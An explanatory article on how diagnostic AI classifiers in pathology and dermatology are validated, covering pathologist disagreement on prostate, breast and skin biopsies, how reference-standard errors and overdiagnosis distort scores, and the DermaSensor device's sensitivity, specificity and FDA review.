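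In *Foundation Models*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) report the main validation, on more than 100,000 biopsy cores from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. The effect of changing pathologists is easier to see in a smaller test of the frozen classifier in Iraq. For *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) collected 339 slides from 185 consecutive patients at a hospital in Erbil. Two Iraqi pathologists graded nearly all of the slides, and a Norwegian specialist graded 59.

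The classifier had a quadratic kappa of 0.869 against the first Iraqi pathologist. Its results against the second were similar, though they agreed somewhat less on whether cancer was present. The researchers also tested two programs built on general-purpose pathology models. Averaged over all three programs and all three pathologists, the kappa was 0.801 between program and pathologist and 0.799 between one pathologist and another.

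That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two averages come from different mixtures of cases. The researchers stratified the Norwegian pathologist's 59 slides by grade instead of taking a simple random sample, and kappa depends on the mix of grades. The Norwegian is in two of the three pairs of pathologists, but in only a third of the pairings between program and pathologist.

The Iraqi study also rechecked marked errors, of which the classifier had made five among 337 slides when measured against both Iraqi pathologists. When the Norwegian specialist regraded the slides that at least two of the three programs had got badly wrong, four of the classifier's five errors disappeared. At least some of the apparent machine error was therefore disagreement between pathologists, a problem that is even worse for certain breast and skin biopsies.

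The second plan covers Swedish biopsies taken between 1998 and 2015. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, acknowledge that when different pathologists grade overlapping sets of cases, it is hard to separate the classifier's errors from the pathologists' inconsistencies. They chose the grades of one pathologist, who had graded nearly all of the cores by current rules, as the reference standard throughout. For a smaller number of cores, they had grades from three pathologists and could compare the classifier with each.

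The results came out in May 2026 and cover 10,366 cores from 1,028 patients. Sensitivity for cancer was 96.9% in one group of patients and 96.2% in the other, with specificities of 93.2% and 92.1%. The comparison with three pathologists gave two very different pictures:

| Cores | Average kappa of each pathologist with the other two | Average kappa of the classifier with all three |
|---|---|---|
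| 548 cancers on which two pathologists had disagreed | 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 347 cores chosen at random | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.90 |

The classifier's agreement with pathologists was 0.62 on the disputed cores and 0.90 on the random cores. The difference comes mainly from how the researchers picked the cores, since the disputed set contains only difficult cancers. Ji and colleagues conclude that the classifier performs on a par with experienced specialists. The random cores support this reasonably well, although the classifier is at the bottom of the human range there. The disputed cores are poor evidence for it because two of the three pathologists disagreed with each other on the Gleason score of every one, which was the condition for including it. This lowers both pathologists' averages, while the classifier's average includes no pair chosen for disagreeing.

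The classifier's grades for these Swedish patients could also be checked without relying on any pathologist's opinion, because the national cancer register recorded who later died of prostate cancer. Ji and colleagues used the classifier to assign each of 965 patients a single grade, then compared death rates with those in group 1. The rate was about twice as high in group 3 and between 4.7 and 6.8 times as high in group 5, depending on the Gleason score. Group 2 did not differ clearly from group 1. The classifier found no cancer in the biopsies of 58 patients with confirmed diagnoses, 18 of whom died of the disease.

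The classifier's grades therefore contain real information about the cancer. But the researchers had no comparable patient-level grades from pathologists, so they could not test whether those would have predicted the deaths better or worse than the classifier's.

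## Breast and skin biopsies on which pathologists disagree

Pathologists usually grade prostate tissue after they have found cancer, but with many breast and skin biopsies they disagree about whether the tissue is cancer at all. Two large American studies led by Joann Elmore, a physician at the University of Washington, measured how often pathologists agree on these biopsies.

### 240 breast biopsies

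For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists from eight states. Each read 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, one slide per biopsy, which gave 6,900 readings. Three specialists in breast pathology set the reference standard. They read all 240 slides independently, all agreed on 180, and settled the other 60 by discussion.

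The researchers used four categories. Atypia is an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive cancer they have spread into the surrounding tissue.

| Panel's diagnosis | Biopsies | Pathologists agreed | Gave a milder diagnosis | Gave a more severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
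| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 4% | – |

Agreement was by far the worst on atypia. Of the 27 pathologists who read one such slide, nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. A woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have surgery, radiation or hormone treatment that she doesn't need.

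The scale partly explains this, because a reader can misjudge a category at either end in only one direction. But DCIS also has categories on both sides, and pathologists matched the panel on 84% of DCIS readings.

The 48% for atypia is the rate at which the participating pathologists agreed with a panel of three respected colleagues, and it is less clear that those who disagreed were wrong. The panel members' own first readings matched their final diagnosis on only 80% of the atypia cases. When Elmore and colleagues replaced the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common one in 17 contested cases, the results barely changed. They add that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' do.

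Pathologists don't agree with their own earlier diagnoses much more often than they agree with each other. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who reread the same cases after six months repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but for only 53% of atypia.

If DCIS and invasive cancer count as positive and the other two categories as negative, the full table of readings gives the individual pathologists a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 89.7% against the panel. The specificity would be higher in clinical practice, where atypia makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, because half of the negative biopsies in the test were atypia.

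### 240 skin biopsies

Elmore's interest in skin came from a biopsy of her own, which received three different readings ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists in ten states each read 48 slides, again from a pool of 240. The slides showed melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Three experienced dermatopathologists, specialists in skin tissue, set the reference standard by the same method of independent reading and discussion.

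The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for the same slide. The researchers grouped the terms into five classes according to the treatment each would normally lead to. At least eight months after the first reading, 118 of the pathologists read the slides again without being told they had seen them before.

| Class | Example | Suggested treatment | Agreement with the panel | Agreement with own first reading |
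|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common mole | None | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Removal with a margin under 5 mm | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | Removal with a margin of 5 to 10 mm | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Removal with a margin of at least 1 cm | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | As for class IV, possibly with a lymph node biopsy and drugs | 72% | 83% |

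One percentage column groups the slides by the panel's class, and the other groups them by the pathologist's own first verdict. Both columns dip in the middle.

On the slides that the panel put in class III, 54% of readings were milder than the panel's and only 6% were more severe. The choice of panel may have contributed to this imbalance. When a lesion is on the border between a severely abnormal mole and a thin melanoma, dermatopathologists tend to call it a melanoma, while general surgical pathologists more often call it a mole, according to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*. Elmore and colleagues therefore also compared the readings with the most common answer among the 74 participants with dermatopathology training and with the most common answer among all 187. Disagreement stayed above 40% in classes II, III and IV with both standards.

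Overall, the pathologists matched the panel on 52% of readings. But the researchers had deliberately filled the test with difficult lesions, and in one large American health plan 83.1% of such biopsies belonged to class I. When reweighted to that case mix, the readings match the panel 82.8% of the time, slightly less than the 83.1% that a rule putting every biopsy in class I would achieve. The reweighted figures for each class are more useful to a patient, because they show how often a panel would confirm a given diagnosis: 92% of the time for class I, but only 26% for class II, 35% for class III and 51% for class IV.

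### Later studies

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), the main later test, used 792 suspicious lesions as they arrived at eight German university hospitals. Eight experts from other hospitals classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, including 238 of the 373 moles but only ten of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. Among invasive melanomas, they all agreed on 77% of those thicker than a millimetre and 22% of the thinner ones.

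No diagnosis had a majority for 72 lesions, so the most experienced of the eight experts decided. That expert diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and 37 of the 72 lesions were given that label. Haggenmüller and colleagues offer the collection to researchers who develop classifiers, but nearly one in five of its invasive melanomas was labeled without a majority.

A breast study included in the systematic review *Lost in digitization* found a similar pattern on digital slides, with 37% agreement for atypia and 94% for invasive cancer. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx. Measured against two experts, their sensitivity was 83% for invasive cancer, 61% for high-grade precancerous changes and 45% for low-grade ones. They also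 had difficulty with normal tissue, for which sensitivity was only 55%.

### What errors in the reference standard do to a score

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have severe disease, and the reference standard identifies 90% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the other patients severe. Individual pathologists performed about this well against the breast panel. The reference standard would label 140 patients severe, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, and miss five.

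A perfect classifier flags all 50 truly severe patients and no one else. Only 45 of them are among the 140 patients labelled severe, so its measured sensitivity is 45/140, or 32%. It clears 855 of the 860 patients labelled not severe, for a specificity of 99.4%. The classifier would appear to miss about two thirds of severe cases, when it misses none.

| Classifier | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
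|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 100% | 32% | 99.4% |
| Errs independently of the reference | 90% | 90% | 36% | 89.5% |
| Copies every error of the reference | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The last two classifiers are equally good at finding severe disease and differ only in whether they make their mistakes on the same patients as the reference standard. The one that does has a measured sensitivity of 100%, while the one with independent errors has 36%. The classifier with independent errors still scores slightly higher than the perfect one, because some of its false alarms fall on patients whom the reference also mislabels.

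The perfect classifier's measured sensitivity is low almost entirely because the reference wrongly labelled 95 patients severe. If the reference caught all 50 severe patients but still mislabelled 10% of the others, measured sensitivity would rise only to 34%. If it still missed five severe patients but mislabelled just 1% of the others, the figure would be 83%. The effect also depends on prevalence. With 500 severe patients in the 1,000 and the original error rates, the perfect classifier would score 90% on both sensitivity and specificity.

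Real classifiers probably fall between independence and copying, since a program can learn its pathologists' habits along with the disease. Some cases are also hard for both classifiers and physicians. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested dermatologists on skin images that classifiers had misjudged. The dermatologists' accuracy fell well below published levels, and they missed every basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. If their opinions had been the reference standard for those images, many of the classifiers' mistakes would have counted as correct.

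### Overdiagnosis

The calculation assumes that some patients truly have severe disease and that the reference standard merely fails to identify them. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and H. Gilbert Welch, who studies the harms of cancer screening, question the category itself in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2019). They write about overdiagnosis, the detection of abnormalities that meet the pathological definition of cancer but would never have caused symptoms or death.

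An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient, so it differs from a false positive. *Lost in digitization* makes this distinction and notes that none of the 12 studies it reviewed reported the extent of overdiagnosis. Suppose 100 patients have tumours that every pathologist would call cancer, but 20 of the tumours are harmless. A classifier that flags all 100 has a sensitivity of 100%. One that flags only the 80 harmful tumours has a sensitivity of 80%, because researchers would count the 20 harmless ones as missed cancers.

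The two physicians restated their argument for a general audience in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. They argue that the labels a program learns from include harmless cancers. If the program then finds subtler abnormalities on mammograms, more women will have biopsies, and pathologists will judge more tissue from the gray area where they agree least. Riboldi (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* that the two also worry that faster and cheaper reading will encourage physicians to order more examinations.

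Some evidence suggests that pathologists now apply the label "melanoma" more broadly than they used to. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread old slides without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that had been called abnormal moles 20 years earlier. A program trained on the newer labels would classify more of the same tissue as melanoma than one trained on the older labels. The rereading alone doesn't show which diagnosis was right, since the earlier pathologists may have missed real melanomas.

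The argument's point about labels seems hard to dispute, because scoring a classifier only on how well it reproduces a diagnosis doesn't measure how well it separates dangerous from harmless cancers. The prediction of more biopsies is less certain. It depends on where a clinic sets the threshold and whom it examines, and a program could also be used to reduce the number of biopsies. Young pathologists also learn from older pathologists' labels, so the problem is older than the software, though a widely used program could spread one version of the label much faster.

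*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which cells to count, and Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. On this view, an accuracy of 94% means that the program agrees with a particular consensus on a particular sample, not that it is right about 94% of patients.

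Most published scores measure how often a classifier agrees with pathologists' labels. But a diagnosis is useful largely because it helps predict whether a tumour will spread, and it can be judged on that too. Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on a single pathologist's label, and they differ in how closely they reflect whether the tumour spreads.

### Larger panels

The simplest remedy is to ask more experts. Suppose three pathologists each judge 90% of severe and 90% of non-severe cases correctly, and make their errors independently. Their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. In the example with 50 severe patients in 1,000, using this verdict raises a perfect classifier's measured sensitivity from 32% to 65%. With five pathologists, it reaches 86%. Even with a good panel, measured sensitivity can therefore be well below the true value when severe disease is rare.

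The gain also depends on pathologists making independent errors, and the disputed biopsies suggest that they often don't. When most pathologists are likely to misread a case, a majority vote is less accurate than a single pathologist. For example, if each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Discussion may help in such cases, although the most senior or most confident pathologist can dominate it.

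Panels also lose their value as a check if their members use the classifier when labelling test slides, because the classifier is then partly scored against itself. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues had their eight pathologists read the larynx biopsies with and without a classifier. With the classifier, the average weighted kappa between pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Some of this was real improvement, since their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% to 89%. But they still missed invasive cancer in 35 readings, and in 19 of those the classifier had missed it too. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working alone.

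### Labels that keep the disagreement

Adamson and Welch propose recording the disagreement instead of settling it by vote. A diverse panel would label each biopsy as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Patients with disputed biopsies could then consider less invasive treatment.

The size of that middle group depends on the size of the panel. If each member has a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, three members will be unanimous on about 73% of biopsies and eight members on about 43%. Two hospitals with panels of different sizes would put different shares of the same patients in the middle group. Adamson and Welch also suggest that patients whose biopsies are disputed have a better prognosis. The German results fit this, because the experts disagreed mostly about thin and non-invasive melanomas, which are less likely to spread. But Haggenmüller and colleagues did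 not follow the patients to see whether the disputed lesions were less dangerous.

A finer-grained version keeps the split of votes. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that a majority vote treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. Their "soft" version of the AUC counts the six-vote image as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. When they compared four neural networks on skin images and chest X-rays, using the soft AUC changed which network came first on several tasks. The skin labels came from students who rated features such as colour and asymmetry, so the experiment doesn't show which network would diagnose melanoma best.

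In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting scores separately by level of expert agreement. They reason that if 60% of experts give the majority answer on a set of cases, another expert of the same kind should match it about 60% of the time and has almost no chance of scoring 80 out of 100. Random guessing between two options would score about 50. They tested this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed and 63% where the five split three to two.

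Disputed cases can therefore make a weak classifier look better than it is. On the X-rays with unanimous labels, the radiologists beat two leading AI models at spotting medical devices by more than 20 points on F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Where the labels were split, the models scored about four points higher than the radiologists, mainly because the radiologists' scores had dropped.

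Separate reporting prevents this confusion, but the unanimous cases include few of the difficult ones. In the German collection, only ten of the 73 non-invasive melanomas would remain in the unanimous group. A classifier could score very well on that group and still be useless for the decision pathologists find hardest.

Gitau favours soft labels too, and would let a program decline to judge a case when its confidence is low. This seems sensible in a clinic, provided the declined cases still appear in the results. Otherwise a program can score higher by skipping difficult patients. The FDA warns of the same problem when unclear results are discarded.

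None of these labels deals with overdiagnosis on its own. A soft label of 0.6 means that six experts in ten called the tumour cancer, which is different from a 60% chance that it is dangerous. A harmless tumour that all ten experts call cancer still gets a soft label of 1.0.

### Patient outcomes as the reference standard

A patient's outcome is the most direct evidence of whether a cancer was dangerous, but treatment changes that outcome. Suppose 100 patients have tumours that would kill them if left alone, and surgery saves 80. Another 100 have harmless tumours and undergo the same surgery. A register will later show 20 deaths and 180 survivors, with nothing to distinguish the 80 patients whom surgery saved from the 100 who never needed it. If researchers use death as the reference standard, a classifier that flagged exactly the 100 dangerous tumours will appear to have raised 80 false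 alarms.

In the skin study, the suggested margin of removal increased with the class of the lesion, so a difference in survival between classes could reflect the surgery as well as the lesion. The deaths in the Swedish prostate register have a similar limitation, but there it probably strengthens the evidence for the grades. If treatment saved some of the men with high-grade cancer, the difference in risk between grades would have been larger without it.

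Follow-up is better at revealing missed cancers, because patients with a benign diagnosis usually go untreated. It still takes time, and its results are hard to interpret when the biopsy led to the removal of more tissue. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to agree. In all ten cases, a later vacuum-assisted excision (a needle procedure that removes more tissue) was benign and the next annual mammogram was normal, so the biopsies probably hadn't missed a cancer nearby. These results can't show whether the abnormal cells would have become cancer if left in place, and one year would be too short to tell.

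Patients under active surveillance provide some of the missing information. But physicians choose these patients because their cancers look mild, so they provide little information about cancers that pathologists consider dangerous.

A randomized trial can estimate overdiagnosis without identifying which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers would randomly assign patients to physicians who use the classifier or to physicians who don't. If the first group had more cancers diagnosed but, after long follow-up, no fewer advanced cancers or deaths, many of the extra diagnoses were probably overdiagnoses. For slow-growing cancers, such a trial could take more than a decade, and the developers would probably have replaced the classifier by then.

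## A skin cancer device and ten phone apps: high sensitivity with many false alarms

Primary care physicians often have to decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious mole or sore to a dermatologist. In January 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device meant to help with this decision. Its main test scored the device and physicians on the same lesions, using biopsies as the reference standard. The device missed far fewer cancers than the physicians did, but it also flagged almost four in five harmless lesions. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to refer someone needlessly.

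### DermaSensor's pivotal study

The physician touches a fibre-optic tip to the lesion. A lamp shines white light into the skin, and a sensor measures how much the tissue scatters back at each wavelength. A classifier uses this pattern to return either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores indicating a closer resemblance to malignant lesions. The FDA limits the device to physicians who are not dermatologists, patients aged 40 or over, and lesions that the physician already finds suspicious. Physicians may not use it for screening or rely on it alone.

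The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics has republished, describes the pivotal study. Thirty primary care physicians in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. The physicians assessed each lesion themselves, scanned it without seeing the result, and biopsied it. Two to five dermatopathologists then checked each pathology finding.

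The biopsies showed 90 basal cell carcinomas, 86 squamous cell carcinomas, 29 melanomas and 19 highly atypical moles. The study counted all 224 as cancers, although a highly atypical mole is not strictly malignant. In a smaller test of the same device, the researchers left such moles out of the malignant group, partly because dermatopathologists often disagree about them.

| | Cancer by biopsy | Benign by biopsy | Total |
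|---|---|---|---|
| Device: "Investigate Further" | 214 | 1,074 | 1,288 |
| Device: "Monitor" | 10 | 281 | 291 |
| Total | 224 | 1,355 | 1,579 |

The device's sensitivity was therefore 95.5% and its specificity 20.7%. The physicians' own assessments had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. These rates correspond to about 186 cancers found, 38 missed, 734 benign lesions cleared and 621 false alarms.

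The device correctly classified 495 of the 1,579 lesions, an accuracy of 31%. The physicians' accuracy was 58%, and calling every lesion benign would have given 86%. Accuracy mostly reflects specificity here because six in seven lesions were benign.

Before the scan, a lesion in this study had a 14.2% chance of being cancer. A result of "Investigate Further" raised the chance to only 16.6%, while "Monitor" lowered it to 3.4%. "Monitor" was therefore the more informative result, but only 18% of the lesions received it. In a separate study where physicians scanned 64 lesions repeatedly, a lesion with a "Monitor" result got the same result on another scan only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for "Investigate Further".

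The device's sensitivity was lower for melanoma than for all the lesions combined. It missed five of the 29 melanomas, compared with two of the 90 basal cell carcinomas, two of the 86 squamous cell carcinomas and one of the 19 atypical moles. Its sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous of these cancers, was 82.8%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 94%.

### How bad is a missed cancer?

Suppose missing a cancer is R times as bad as raising a false alarm. The total harm of a policy, counted in false alarms, is then its number of false alarms plus R times its number of missed cancers. Three simple policies compare as follows for the lesions in the pivotal study.

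| Policy | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 224 | 0 | 224R |
| Follow the device | 10 | 1,074 | 10R + 1,074 |
| Refer everybody | 0 | 1,355 | 1,355 |

Following the device does less harm than referring nobody if

10R + 1,074 < 224R, so R > 1,074 / 214 ≈ 5.0

and less harm than referring everybody if

10R + 1,074 < 1,355, so R < 281 / 10 ≈ 28.1

The device causes about five false alarms for every cancer it finds, compared with referring nobody. Referring everybody would catch the cancers the device misses, but would cause about 28 more false alarms for each one. Using the device is the best of the three policies for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is between 5 and 28 times as bad as a needless referral. Referring everybody is a plausible policy here because the lesions were all suspicious and the physicians in the study biopsied every one.

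A fourth policy is to follow the primary care physicians' own judgement. The physicians missed 38 cancers and raised 621 false alarms, so this policy's total harm is 38R + 621. It does less harm than referring nobody once R exceeds about 3.3. The device finds 28 more cancers than the physicians but raises 453 more false alarms, so it does less harm than they do only once R exceeds 453 / 28, or about 16.

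| How many false alarms a missed cancer is worth | Best of the four policies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3.3 | Refer nobody |
| 3.3 to 16 | Follow the physician |
| 16 to 28 | Follow the device |
| More than 28 | Refer everybody |

The upper limit of 28 is quite uncertain because it is based on ten missed cancers. The published interval for the device's sensitivity is 91.7% to 97.6%, or about 19 to 5 misses, which would put the upper limit anywhere from 15 to 52. If the true sensitivity is 91.7% and the physicians' figures are accurate, the device is not the best of the four at any value of R.

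The range in which the device beats both referring nobody and referring everybody also depends on prevalence. If only 5% of the lesions were cancer and the device kept its sensitivity and specificity, that range would shift from 5–28 false alarms per missed cancer to 16–88. Someone who considers a missed cancer as bad as ten false alarms would use the device in the original group but refer nobody in the group with 5% cancer. Screening healthy people would push the range higher still.

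The FDA did not publish a value for R. It accepted the low specificity because it considered a missed cancer, especially a missed melanoma, much more dangerous than a false alarm, and because the device only supplements the physician's judgement. That seems reasonable, but the same argument would support referring everybody, so the case for the device needs an upper limit on R as well as a lower one.

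A single R also treats all cancers alike. Suppose a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 false alarms and any other missed cancer is as bad as 10. Averaged over the 224 cancers, a miss would then be as bad as about 22 false alarms, which is inside the device's range. But half of the device's misses were melanomas, so its total harm equals 5 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 1,074 = 1,624 false alarms, against 1,355 for referring everybody. The average gives the wrong answer because the device misses melanomas more often than other cancers.

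The harm of each false alarm also depends on how many there are. A few extra referrals take some time and cause some worry, but a thousand could lengthen a dermatology clinic's waiting list and delay the diagnosis of other patients' cancers. A physician who keeps watching a lesion rated "Monitor" may catch the cancer later, which would make the miss less harmful than it looks in the table.

### Youden's index

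The pivotal study had two main goals. The device had to be more sensitive than the physicians, and its sensitivity and specificity had to add up to more than 1. The second goal is a condition on Youden's index, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals the share of cancers a program flags minus the share of benign lesions it flags. A program that flags every lesion has an index of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A program that flags lesions at random also has an index of 0. If it flags 95.5% of all lesions, it will catch about 95.5% of the cancers, the same as DermaSensor, but clear only about 4.5% of the benign lesions. DermaSensor flagged 95.5% of the cancers and 79.3% of the benign lesions, so its index is 0.16.

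An index above 0 is an easy goal to meet, because it shows only that the device does better than chance. At this sensitivity, any specificity above 4.5% would have been enough. The physicians' index was 0.37, more than twice the device's.

The FDA summary lists how many lesions received each score from the device and how many of those were cancer, so readers can easily recalculate the results for a different threshold.

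| Refer the patient if | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive result | 214 | 10 | 1,074 | 95.5% | 20.7% | 0.16 |
| Score 3 or higher | 194 | 30 | 679 | 86.6% | 49.9% | 0.37 |
| Score 6 or higher | 153 | 71 | 308 | 68.3% | 77.3% | 0.46 |
| Score 10 | 38 | 186 | 24 | 17.0% | 98.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician thinks so | 186 | 38 | 621 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 0.37 |

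Youden's index is highest with the threshold at score 6, but the device would then miss 71 of the 224 cancers, which few physicians would accept. The index peaks there because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In this study, one point of sensitivity is 2.24 cancers and one point of specificity is 13.55 benign lesions, so a missed cancer counts as much as 13.55 / 2.24, or about six, false alarms. In accuracy, a missed cancer counts as much as one false alarm. Both measures contain a value of R that nobody chose, and the value in Youden's index changes with the case mix. In a group with 1% cancers, a missed cancer would count as much as 99 false alarms in the index.

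The table also suggests that the device and the physicians differ mostly in their thresholds. At the physicians' sensitivity of 83%, which falls between the device's thresholds at scores 3 and 4, the device's specificity would be about 56%, compared with 54% for the physicians. The device's advantage is clearer at high sensitivity. According to the FDA summary, physicians cautious enough to find 95.5% of the cancers would have cleared only 9.0% of the benign lesions, while the device cleared 20.7%. The AUC was 0.79 for the device and 0.74 for the physicians.

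A clinic could not simply set its own threshold at a score of 3 or 6, because the scores vary too much. When physicians repeated a scan, scores from 1 to 8 came out the same less than 37.5% of the time.

### Lesions that nobody biopsied

All these figures come from lesions that a physician thought worth a biopsy. Lesions that looked harmless were left out of the study, even if they were cancerous. This is a form of verification bias, the error that arises when cases with a confirmed diagnosis differ from those without one.

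The selection probably makes the specificity look worse than it would be on all lesions, because it removes the benign lesions that are easiest to recognize. The data the developers had earlier used to tune the classifier support this. Its specificity was 20.6% on benign lesions that physicians had biopsied and 33.0% on lesions they had left alone. But the second group was classed as benign by clinical judgement, without a biopsy.

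The device's sensitivity is probably lower across all lesions than in the study, because the selection also removes cancers that don't look like cancer, and the device may have trouble with some of the same cancers as physicians. The selection inflates the physicians' sensitivity even more, since they had already found every cancer in the study suspicious enough to biopsy.

Suppose the 30 physicians also dismissed 5,000 other lesions at a glance, and 50 of those were cancer. Suppose the device would have flagged 35 of the 50 cancers and cleared 33% of the 4,950 benign lesions. Adding these invented lesions to the real ones changes all four scores.

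| | Biopsied lesions only | All lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Device, sensitivity | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| Device, specificity | 20.7% | 30.4% |
| Physicians, sensitivity | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Physicians, specificity | 54.2% | 90.2% |

The physicians' specificity rises most because the study left out all the moles they had correctly ignored. It also left out the cancers they had ignored.

How much this matters depends on how physicians use the device. The FDA allows it only for lesions that are already suspicious, and the study's figures are about right for those. But a physician who owns the device may start to scan lesions that would not otherwise have caused concern. In the example, scanning those lesions would find 35 more cancers and raise about 3,300 more false alarms, or 95 for each additional cancer.

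### Physicians with and without the device

The FDA authorized DermaSensor as an aid, so how physicians use its result is more relevant. *DERM-SUCCESS FDA Pivotal Study* (2025) reports a reader study in which 108 primary care physicians judged images of 50 lesions, 25 malignant and 25 benign, and decided whether to refer the patient, both with and without the device's result.

| | Without the device | With the device |
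|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of referral | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Specificity of referral | 44.2% | 32.4% |
| Youden's index | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AUC | 0.708 | 0.762 |
| Assessments made with high confidence | 36.8% | 53.4% |

With the device, the average physician referred about two more of the 25 cancers and three more of the 25 benign lesions. Cancer makes up a far smaller share of lesions in practice. At the prevalence of the pivotal study, the same changes would mean about eight more false alarms for each additional cancer found. That is fewer than the 16 if the device replaced the physician, although the two figures come from different physicians and different lesions. The physicians' specificity with the device was still higher than the device's own, so they evidently overruled some of its false alarms.

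With the device, the physicians' accuracy at the threshold they actually used fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, although their confidence rose a lot. Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity because half the lesions were malignant. The FDA summary concludes that overall accuracy improved, but it bases this on the higher AUC, which rose because the physicians ranked the lesions better with the device. They also became more willing to refer, and the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit of better ranking.

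Physicians became more cautious, and their judgement improved modestly. Telling them to refer more patients could have produced some of the extra sensitivity. The result is not necessarily bad, because most people would accept a few more referrals to find another cancer.

Melanoma made up only a fifth of the malignant lesions in that test, so the FDA summary includes two other reader studies with more pigmented lesions. In both, physicians answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the device's result. Sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% in the first study, with 77 physicians, and from 70.2% to 79.1% in the second, with 118. Specificity fell from 45.7% to 35.1% in the first and from 44.2% to 38.6% in the second.

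The summary also reports how often physicians changed their decisions in the first of these two studies. They corrected 248 decisions that would have missed a cancer and changed 49 correct referrals into misses. The FDA takes the ratio of about five to one as evidence of an overall benefit, but the ratio excludes benign lesions that physicians decided to refer after seeing the result.

No patient's care depended on the answers in these studies. Physicians judging images in a test may refer more or less readily than they would in an office where patients wait a long time to see a dermatologist.

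### The US order of March 2026

The FDA later set rules for related devices that dermatologists use. Its final order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, took effect in April 2026. It moves two kinds of device, represented by the approved products MelaFind and Nevisense, from the strictest regulatory class to the middle one. Manufacturers of similar devices can now use a shorter review but must meet a list of requirements. DermaSensor falls under a separate regulation because its users are not dermatologists.

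For lesions with high metastatic potential, meaning those likely to spread, the device's sensitivity must be at least 90%, unless the manufacturer can give a clinical reason for accepting less. The order sets no minimum specificity, and the manufacturer need only justify clinically whatever specificity it reports. A program that flagged every lesion would therefore pass the numerical test, but it would also have to help dermatologists characterize lesions more accurately than they do without it. The order does not specify how to measure this accuracy, so a manufacturer might rely on the AUC, which can rise while the share of correct decisions falls.

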